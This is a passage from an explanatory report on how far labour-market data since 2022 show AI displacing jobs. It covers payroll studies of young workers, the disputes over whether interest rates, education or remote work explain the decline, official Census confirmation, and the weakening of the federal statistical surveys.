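3. Dividing the largest fall in the interval, 4.9 percent, by 11 gives about 0.45. The data are therefore compatible with employment falling by up to 0.45 percent for each percentage point of working time spent with AI.
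4. Over the same period, people reported saving about 35 minutes for every 100 minutes they worked with AI. Under full conversion, employment would fall by 0.35 percent for each percentage point.

Since 0.35 is less than 0.45, the comparison does not exclude full conversion. Full conversion would have reduced employment in the exposed group by about 4 percent relative to the other group, and the study could exclude only falls larger than 4.9 percent, or about two million jobs in a group of 40 million workers.

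| Comparison | Period | 95 percent interval for relative employment | Largest response not excluded | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | Early 2022 to early 2026 | −5.0 to +7.6 percent | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | Late 2022 to early 2025 | −4.9 to +6.3 percent | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The Budget Lab comparison nearly excludes full conversion, and small changes in method can change the result. One version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, excluded it when the researchers ran their simulation 499 times. When they ran it nearly two million times for greater precision, the bound was 0.38, just above the benchmark of 0.36, so that version no longer excluded full conversion.

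None of this is evidence that AI has eliminated millions of jobs. In both comparisons, the central estimate is that employment grew slightly faster in the exposed occupations. Full conversion is also hard to reconcile with the national figures if most of the people affected became unemployed. A loss of 3.5 million jobs is about 2 percent of the labor force, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the unemployment rate stayed between 4.0 and 4.2 percent from May 2024 to July 2025. Full conversion would be harder to notice if it happened mostly through slower hiring over several years.

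The calculation also needs several strong assumptions:

- Employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation.
- Nothing else has affected more exposed occupations differently from less exposed ones.
- Displaced workers do not move into the less exposed group, where they would raise employment and exaggerate the difference.
- The people in the AI survey are comparable with those in the employment data, although one covers adults aged 18 to 64 and the employment weights cover all ages.

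Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some choices about data and method after seeing the relevant results, which makes a difference as small as 0.39 versus 0.36 less convincing.

The assumption that AI time is proportional to exposure matters most. The Budget Lab comparison could exclude full conversion only if AI time rose at least 10 percent more steeply with exposure than the researchers assume. Across 22 broad occupational groups, they found that it rose only about a quarter as steeply as they assume. They caution that broad groups may not represent individual occupations, but if the true relationship is that weak, the null results exclude even less.

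Other evidence suggests that AI use does not divide neatly between exposed and unexposed occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that in only 40 percent do at least half use it. Figures on AI hours by occupation would help more if they were less erratic. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows the AI-assisted share of scientists' work hours rising from 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7 percent two quarters later, then falling to 10.1 percent.

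Displacement could also exceed the full-conversion benchmark, because the survey asks employed people how much time AI saves them. If an insurer replaces its phone staff with an automated system, the workers who lost those jobs cannot report the hours it saves. The benchmark therefore leaves out more displacement as AI does more work without an employee using it.

Null results should become more informative as people use AI more. If the difference in AI time between Chandar's two groups doubled to 22 percentage points and the confidence interval stayed the same, the bound would fall from 0.45 to about 0.22. That lower bound would easily rule out full conversion if the ratio of time saved to time used stayed at its present level.

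### Why sudden changes appear late in the count by occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that sudden changes appear "only gradually" in the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey because each estimate pools six panels. The survey may therefore be slow to show displacement by AI, even though its sample is far larger than the household survey's.

Suppose an occupation has 300,000 workers, and early in 2027 employers replace 60,000 of them with software. The employers hire the same number of people for other work, so their total employment does not change. If the panels are weighted equally and the data are published in spring as usual, the official count would change as follows.

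| Estimate for | Panels collected after the cut | Published employment | Usual publication date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 1 of 6 | 290,000 | Spring 2028 |
| May 2028 | 3 of 6 | 270,000 | Spring 2029 |
| May 2029 | 5 of 6 | 250,000 | Spring 2030 |
| May 2030 | 6 of 6 | 240,000 | Spring 2031 |

The full loss would appear four years after it happened. Someone looking at the table in 2030 would also see a steady decline over several years and might mistake the sudden loss for a slow trend.

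Pooling can assign losses to the wrong occupation. The government updates each employer's total employment from unemployment insurance records, but for older panels it assumes that the mix of occupations has stayed the same. If an insurer with 200 claims clerks and 800 other employees dismisses 100 clerks after answering the survey, its recorded total falls to 900. Statisticians applying the old mix would then estimate 180 clerks and 720 others, when there are really 100 clerks and 800 others. The estimate places 80 of the 100 lost jobs in the wrong occupations, which makes exposed and unexposed occupations look more alike.

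Meng and Chen used these data to compare 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. The May 2025 estimate includes panels from as far back as November 2022, when hardly anyone used generative AI at work. They put the share of work hours involving AI at zero for the first two panels and 4.9 percent for the last, with an average of about 2.5 percent. The estimate therefore reflects only about half of the AI use that its date suggests.

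Under full conversion, employment in an occupation with 100 percent exposure would have fallen by 7 to 8 percent relative to one with no exposure. The comparison could rule out only falls of more than about 12 percent, so its standard error would have to be 51 to 64 percent smaller to rule out full conversion.

The main analysis compares occupations within the same broad group, such as office work. In a comparison across all occupations, the more exposed ones had grown significantly more slowly. But the same comparison for 2016 to 2019 shows a similar, somewhat weaker pattern that falls just short of statistical significance, so the slower growth may have begun long before ChatGPT.

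### Losses that never become unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main measure because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. Fewer job advertisements in one occupation may do no harm if a related occupation is hiring more. They argue that most harmful effects of AI should include a period of higher unemployment. That argument is reasonable for mass layoffs, but people can also lose out without being counted as unemployed.

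Suppose a bank usually hires 500 graduates a year as junior analysts and, because of AI, hires only 300. The bank has displaced 200 people without dismissing anyone. Some of them may stay in education or take jobs in shops, so they don't count as unemployed. Those who are looking for their first job do count, but they have no previous occupation, so researchers cannot assign them to the group exposed to AI.

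Massenkoff and McCrory looked for missing hires directly. The household survey interviews the same people in successive months, so they could calculate how many people aged 22 to 25 had started a new job in an exposed occupation since the month before. Only about 2 percent of young people start a job in the least exposed occupations in a given month, so the survey records few new jobs of any kind, and mistakes in people's answers matter more than usual. The average drop of 14 percent they found in the exposed occupations was barely statistically significant, which suggests that the method would have missed a much smaller one.

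The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. In Meng and Chen's figures, 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment in a given month, but only 24 percent find a job. Most of the rest leave the labor force. In places hit by the China trade shock, employment fell by 3.5 times as much as unemployment rose. If AI had the same ratio of effects, an extra 430,000 unemployed people would mean about 1.5 million fewer people in work. The ratio could be quite different for AI, since many exposed workers are highly educated and may find it easier to change occupations than factory workers did.

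Exposure comparisons also miss job losses that affect all occupations equally. If unemployment rises by one percentage point among both programmers and bartenders, the gap between them does not change, and Massenkoff and McCrory would not attribute the increase to AI. They reason that AI still leaves many tasks unaffected, so a general rise probably has another cause.

AI could raise unemployment among bartenders without doing any of their work. Displaced programmers might compete with them for jobs, or stop going to bars because they have less money. The national unemployment rate would include them all, but it would not distinguish them from people who lost their jobs in an ordinary recession.

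## What have the data shown since 2022, and how late?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so economists have four years of data on a possible wave of displacement that is still under way. The first strong evidence that young workers in occupations exposed to AI were falling behind came out in August 2025. A study of official records reported a similar decline by May 2026. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

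### The payroll study of young workers

The August 2025 evidence came from the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University. They used anonymized records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The records include employees' ages, job titles and pay every month, so the researchers could follow groups with very few people in the household survey, such as software developers aged 22 to 25.

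They sort occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could help with, then track employment in each group by age. They include only firms that used ADP for payroll throughout the period, because a large company's switch to another provider would otherwise look like a mass layoff.

The August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month through June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

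The three versions of the study reported declines of 13, 16 and 19 percent, but the gap grew more slowly than those figures suggest. The 13 percent figure and the 16 percent figure from the November 2025 revision are adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment, while the 19 percent figure is the simple comparison above. By that simple comparison, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, according to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

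Even a gap of this size hardly affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among the young workers in those two groups lowers total employment by about half a percent over three and a half years, a period in which total employment in the study grew by 6 percent.

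The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, so layoff figures would not have revealed it either. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to the AI, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly work with it. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but the evidence is weakened because occupations where people hand over the most work, such as customer service, may have had other problems at the same time.

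At the end of August 2025, Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* reported that junior hiring had slowed, as the payroll study had. It used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms and identified companies adopting generative AI from their job advertisements. This design relies less than the payroll study's on estimates of what AI could do in each occupation, but companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

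### Did interest rates cause the decline?

In *The Trouble with Timing* (January 2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argued that the decline had come too soon for AI to be its main cause. Almost half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and few employers could have reorganized their work around AI by then. A Census Bureau survey found that only 3.7 percent of firms were using AI as late as September 2023.

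They instead blamed the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the two economists thought employment in AI-exposed work had begun to fall months before ChatGPT appeared. Google sells AI and benefits if people don't blame AI for job losses, but that doesn't determine whether the objection about timing is correct.

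The Stanford researchers replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed occupations more. But their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies, or young workers in particular.

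The researchers partly conceded the point about timing. When they compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. If a software company stopped hiring in 2023 because it could no longer borrow cheaply, and cut junior programmers and junior office staff by the same percentage, this comparison would show no difference between them. They concluded that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier decline.

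Interest rates are a poor explanation for what happened later. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, although rates had peaked and then come down.

### Education, remote work and earlier trends

The August 2026 revision tests several explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

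| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Education makes the biggest difference. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate falls by half or more, and only the 9.1-point figure remains even weakly significant. One possible reason is that the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, and employers of graduates noticed. This would have reduced hiring in graduate occupations even without AI.

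But the adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect. Language models are good at the book knowledge that universities teach, so an occupation may be exposed to AI because it employs graduates. Even among occupations with few graduates, young workers lost ground in the most exposed jobs, such as bank telling and filing, and gained in the least exposed. Education therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

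Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation than the table suggests. Peter Lambert and a co-author studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The Stanford team followed their method as closely as possible with ADP records and still found a link with AI. The two teams disagree mainly because they use different data, and there is no obvious way to decide which data are better.

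Exposed and less exposed occupations had also been diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers held up much better in jobs that people could do from home. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall were complete by about November 2022 and can be seen as a return to normal. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations well below their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed.

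The fall continued past the pre-pandemic level, which is a good argument that the end of the pandemic boom does not fully explain it. A slower change may have begun earlier and been interrupted by the pandemic, but two years of pre-pandemic data are too few to show one.

### Is it just a weak market for new workers?

Other economists think young people are having trouble because employers are hiring few people of any kind. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which companies keep their staff but create few openings. This makes it hard to find a first job, though people who already have jobs hardly notice. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also names low hiring as a major cause of graduates' difficulties. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* adds that employment rates have grown more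 slowly for young adults than for others at every level of education, including those whose jobs AI barely affects.

A general slowdown in hiring could produce the pattern in the payroll data. Many cooks and warehouse workers start at 18, so the number aged 22 to 25 would hold up for a while as younger workers already in those jobs got older. Accountants usually start after college, so if all employers stopped hiring for two years, the number of young accountants would drop much faster than the number of young cooks.

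Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in starting ages matters less. The sample of workers aged 18 to 21 is smaller and more erratic.

Past recessions also support the business-cycle explanation. Meng and Chen report similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI, so such a decline doesn't prove that AI is responsible. But those earlier declines came with large national job losses, whereas the recent one has continued for more than three years while total employment grew.

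The decline most likely has several overlapping causes. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably account for much of the early part, and AI is a more likely contributor from 2024 onward. Nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share.

### Did official data confirm the decline?

The strongest official evidence is Lee Tucker's Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (2026), which uses quarterly wage records that link workers to employers. These records don't list occupations, so the paper compares combinations of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

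This confirms that the decline extended beyond ADP's clients. It doesn't resolve the dispute about timing, because Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firms were using AI. There were also some signs of change around the start of the pandemic. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in employment.

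A second study of official records, the Census Bureau's *Graduating Into Disruption*, followed in September 2026. It groups graduates by how exposed the usual jobs for their major are to AI. In the most exposed tenth of majors, the likelihood of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent, about as much as for people who graduate into a large recession. About half of the earnings loss came from graduates moving into lower-paid industries, such as restaurants and retail.

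The payroll study found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, and these moves may help explain why. A computer science graduate who ends up waiting tables loses a lot of pay but does not lower the average pay of programmers.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell relative to the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so its result is compatible with no change.

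Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations gaining. The two sources agree closely in the white-collar industries of professional services, information and finance, with relative falls of 23.1 and 21.3 points. The Census Bureau also changed how it estimates immigration in 2024, which distorts comparisons of totals with earlier years. Without the survey's population weights, the gap is 4.7 points. It would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

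### Why some studies still find nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale published the first edition of its tracker on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The tracker measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. If AI were replacing many office workers, their share of all workers should shrink unusually fast. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before the release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

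Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* acknowledges that the method can miss small effects, comparing it to an alarm that would detect a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove. The October 14, 2026 edition of the analysis again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This doesn't contradict the payroll study, which also finds no widespread displacement. A fall in employment among a few percent of workers would barely change the national mix of occupations.

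*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the payroll results because it covers young people directly. Fairlie and Wu used the household survey through August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it. They found no significant increase in unemployment, even relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

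They also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence linking higher unemployment to remote work.

The study tests for a sudden jump in 2026. If hiring began to fall in 2023, three of the four comparison summers already include some of the decline, and a gradual change would be hard to see. The study also measures unemployment, not employment in exposed occupations. The household survey counts the graduates whom the Census Bureau traced to restaurants and shops as employed. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but provides little evidence about whether graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

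Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers' AI use to official employment registers, and released their first paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, in 2025. According to Meng and Chen's summary of Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 results, early-career employment has declined in Denmark too, but the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI. This counts against AI as the main cause, because one would expect those workplaces to have cut back the most. However, employees also use AI without encouragement, and companies may hire fewer people because they expect AI to improve.

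### The missing jobs of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October. It also raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Later that month, a report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, and the group RAISE US highlighted jobs that employers had never filled.

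The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005–2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that "the missing workers aren't being laid off" but were never hired. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole that share hardly changed.

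The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. Actual white-collar employment was about 31.9 million and the projection about 33.4 million, a difference of less than 5 percent after about seven years. A trend about 0.7 percentage points a year slower would leave no missing jobs. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

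The actual change in employment is more informative because it doesn't depend on a projection. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment doesn't usually shrink while other employment grows. But at roughly 17,000 jobs a month, the decline is far too slow to stand out in the monthly total. The upward revision in the October jobs report equaled about five months of the decline.

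### How late was the evidence?

The table lists the main American results in the order in which they came out.

| Study | Data | Last month covered | Released | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, first version | ADP payrolls | July 2025 | August 2025 | 13 percent relative decline at ages 22–25 |
| Budget Lab, first edition | Household survey | August 2025 | October 2025 | No clear effect |
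| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, second version | ADP payrolls | September 2025 | November 2025 | 16 percent relative decline |
| Tucker | Quarterly wage records | June 2025 | By May 2026 | 12 percent decline at ages 22–24 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, third version | ADP payrolls | June 2026 | August 2026 | 19 percent gap by the simpler measure |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey | August 2026 | September 2026 | No significant rise in graduate unemployment |

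The delay depends on which comparison is used to date the decline. In the simple comparison, young workers in exposed occupations began to fall behind around the end of 2022, 33 months before the first version of the payroll study. Within firms, the difference became significant in 2024, between 8 and 19 months before publication. The within-firm result is better evidence of something other than a general slowdown. After the researchers improved their data in 2026, the within-firm estimates still pointed in the same direction but became more sensitive to the method of calculation.

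Official confirmation came about nine months after the first payroll study and nearly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Slow data explain only part of the delay. Even with their usual lag, the quarterly wage records for the first half of 2023 were available around the end of that year. According to Tucker, hiring of young workers had already dropped by then. A first official estimate was possible in 2024, though with only a few quarters of data it would have been hard to tell a lasting decline from the end of the pandemic boom.

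The delay in attributing changes in the labor market to AI has not ended. Four years after ChatGPT's release, the Stanford researchers still describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI.

### Private payrolls and official sources compared

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes ADP results every month in its *Canaries Dashboard*, which covers about 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. Figures for June 2026 were out by July 22. In July, employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed had grown 1.1 percent, according to Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

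| | ADP payrolls | Household survey | Quarterly wage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About three weeks after the month ends | Usually early the next month | Four to six months |
| Coverage | Millions of employees at continuing ADP clients | About 60,000 eligible households | Most payroll jobs |
| Detail | Age and occupation | Age and occupation, but few people in each group | Age and industry |
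| Access | By agreement with ADP; summaries are public | Anonymized answers are public | Tables are public |

The household survey normally comes out sooner than ADP's payroll records, so ADP's main advantage is its size. Only the payroll records are monthly and cover enough people to study a single occupation at a single age. The household survey also has no data for October 2025.

The official wage records cover employers much better than the payroll study does. The study includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and too many large ones. It also leaves out new companies, because it includes only firms that have been ADP clients for years. If young programmers who would once have joined a bank are now joining start-ups, the study picks up the fall in hiring at the bank but not the new jobs at the start-ups. The results were similar when the researchers included firms that entered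 or left the ADP data, but new businesses that never used ADP are still missing.

The greatest weakness of private data is limited access. ADP provides the records under an agreement, helps fund the Stanford lab and may review papers to prevent the release of confidential information. Other economists can download the summary figures, but they cannot examine the individual records or try different methods on them. About 30 percent of the records have no job title, and the researchers fill in what they can from the same worker's other months. The 2026 revision improved this step and the matching of job titles to AI exposure. These improvements made the estimates within firms less stable, which only people with access to the records could have discovered.

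## Is the statistical system getting better at detecting AI displacement?

As of December 2026, official statistics track the spread of AI among businesses better than they did in 2022, but they would probably not reveal displacement any sooner. The main federal job surveys have become less precise, and none of the new federal measures shows how many jobs AI has eliminated. Official statistics remain the main evidence that everyone can check, because few researchers can examine private payroll records such as ADP's.

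### Fewer people answer the surveys

Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for the establishment survey, according to GAO. The 42 percent is a share of all the employers the government selected; among employers already taking part, about 90 percent respond by the third release.

A survey's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews. If the government contacts the same number of households, a fall in the response rate from 87 to 69 percent cuts the number of interviews by 21 percent and widens the margin by about 12 percent.

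GAO found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless met its precision goal for the household survey in every month of fiscal years 2020–2025. The goal was for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant. (The smallest significant change had reached 0.21 points by September 2025, which the bureau presumably rounds to 0.2.) In April 2025, the bureau relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points because it expected response rates to keep falling. In a labor force of 171 million, this raised the smallest monthly change the survey must be able to detect from about 340,000 people to about 510,000. The survey is still more precise than the new rule requires.

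Low response rates can also bias the results if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 70 percent of people with jobs answer, but only 60 percent of the unemployed. If the true unemployment rate rises from 4 to 5 percent, the survey shows a rise from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The measured level is too low, but most of the increase is still visible. The bias would hide displacement only if people became much less likely to answer after losing their jobs.

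The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, even when response rates dropped sharply at the start of the pandemic. None examined the years after 2021. The Census Bureau planned to release an analysis of 2020–2024 in May 2026.

Less is known about how much nonresponse contributes to errors in the establishment survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates this each year but has not published the results because it has trouble matching survey answers to unemployment insurance records. It hired an outside contractor for a better study, due in 2026, and GAO recommended that it publish a summary of any bias.

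The establishment survey also provides less detail because its samples have shrunk. The bureau lowered its target for published monthly estimates from 25,450 to 22,900. It no longer reports jobs in some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing, so displacement in a narrow industry is now easier to miss.

### Large revisions and a missing month

The establishment survey overstated job growth by 598,000 in the year to March 2024 and by 898,000 in the year to March 2025, according to *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker 2026). The second benchmark revision was 0.5 percent of total employment, above the previous ten-year maximum of 0.4 percent, and meant that the monthly reports had overstated job growth by an average of 75,000 a month. An error of that size could have concealed an AI shock that eliminated 75,000 jobs a month until the benchmark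 revision corrected it.

The preliminary revision for the year to March 2026 was much smaller, a reduction of 79,000 jobs. Baker suggests lower immigration may be part of the reason. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also changed its model of business openings and closures to respond faster to current conditions. One small revision is too little evidence that the change worked, and the final figure is not due until February 2027.

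Even small errors matter when employment is barely growing. After the preliminary revision, job growth in the year to March 2026 averaged only about 11,000 a month, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人，远低于市场预期，劳动力市场降温幅度有限*. The revision raised employment estimates for information and finance, two industries where people use AI heavily, and lowered them for retail and manufacturing.

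The household survey has a permanent gap for October 2025 because a government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 stopped the interviews. Employers could look up their October payrolls afterward, so the government recovered that month's count for the establishment survey. It did not try to interview households about October after the shutdown ended, by which time many people would have struggled to remember whether they had looked for work in a particular week.

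One missing month does little harm to a study of a slow trend, but economists who study hiring by comparing the same people's answers in successive months lost two comparisons, September to October and October to November.

### Pressure on the Bureau of Labor Statistics

In August 2025, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a jobs report sharply lowered the estimates for the two previous months. He accused her of rigging the data but offered no evidence, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. Economists of differing political views warned that interference could damage confidence in the figures. In 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the bureau, as commissioner.

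All 14 outside experts GAO interviewed agreed that the bureau's methods follow accepted practice, and 12 considered the jobs report accurate enough for policy and business decisions. The dismissal could still make the statistics less useful as a warning. If the bureau reported a wave of displacement that embarrassed a president, people would have to trust that nobody had delayed or softened the figures. Critics could also claim the bureau had given in to pressure if it reported no displacement.

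In February 2025, the Departments of Labor and Commerce also abolished three committees of outside experts and data users. They had advised the bureau on questions such as how to move the household survey online and how to model business openings. Officials told GAO that they had no plan to replace this advice because of limited resources. One statistician intended to ask for advice on the model of business openings at research conferences, but did not expect to find the same expertise there.

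The most promising remedy for low response rates is an online version of the household survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau plan to introduce in 2027. It could reach people who ignore phone calls, and the money saved on interviewers could pay for a larger sample. But tight funding and staff cuts have slowed the work and forced the agencies to limit their field tests, and they may not finish on time. The tests matter because people may answer differently online, and a change in method could look like a change in unemployment.

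### What businesses report about AI

The Census Bureau asks companies every two weeks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whether they use AI and whether they plan to. Beech points out that a yes-or-no answer does not show how much a company uses AI. A bank where three analysts use a chatbot and a bank that has automated its call center would both answer yes. The technology surveys of 1988–1993 had the same weakness.

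In 2025, the Census Bureau added survey questions about how businesses use AI and whether it is raising or lowering their total employment, according to the Congressional Research Service. These questions are the closest the federal government has come to regularly asking employers about AI displacement. But the survey has a lower response rate than the main federal employer surveys, and companies can report only the effects they know about.

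The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has included more detailed questions about technology, but the questions change from year to year, which makes it hard to track a company's use of AI over time. In 2023 the Bureau asked whether new technology had changed the number of workers or the skills they needed, but did not separate AI from other kinds of automation.

### An official ranking of exposed occupations

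In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first classification of occupations by exposure to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how it combined the work of outside researchers:

1. Take five existing measures of exposure. Three estimate how well AI's abilities match an occupation's work. The other two draw on what people actually do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.
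2. In each measure, replace an occupation's score with the percentage of occupations that score lower.
3. Estimate any missing ranks from the other measures and the occupation's broad group. This was necessary for 211 of 4,155 ranks.
4. Calculate the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two ranks based on use.
5. Sort the occupations into four categories (low, moderate, high and very high) with an algorithm that groups those with similar pairs of medians.

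Suppose bookkeepers rank above 90, 80 and 60 percent of occupations on the theoretical measures, and above 70 and 50 percent on the measures of use. Their median ranks are 80 and 60, and the algorithm groups them with occupations that have similar medians. It put 206 of the 831 occupations in the very high category, according to TechInformed.

The classification could speed up attribution a little. If economists agree in advance on which occupations count as exposed, they have less room to choose a definition after seeing which one gives a striking result.

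But it can't measure the spread of AI, because it only ranks occupations against each other. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, no rank would change. The theoretical measures are also based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. All five measures rely on a Labor Department database called O*NET, four on its descriptions of tasks or work activities and the fifth on its descriptions of required abilities. Beech reports that this database has an average of only 71 observations per occupation, some from as long ago as 2006.

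An occupation with high exposure may still grow. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high category. The bureau projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4 percent.

### Data from technology companies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and that large companies do. The department has signed agreements to receive data from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and Sonderling promised to publish the findings.

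An official said in April 2026 that the hub would open in "the coming months," according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* lists 41 founding partners but still describes the hub's research as future work. The partners include the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed and the payroll and staff-management software companies Workday and UKG. The list does not include ADP or Anthropic, although economists have relied heavily on their data to study AI and jobs.

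These sources could greatly shorten the publication delay. An AI company could see within days that insurers were sending its model three times as many claims to process, but not whether they had dismissed any clerks. A payroll software company could see the dismissals but might not know that the insurers were using AI. The hub would be most useful if it could combine both kinds of records for the same employers, but doing so raises difficult questions about confidentiality.

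Data that companies share voluntarily are also a weak basis for a permanent statistic. A company may stop sharing, change what it records or lose customers, any of which could look like a change in the labor market. AI companies have a stake in how the public sees their effect on jobs. The Labor Department would need to publish its methods and let outside researchers check the results to guard against these problems.

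### What Congress has asked for

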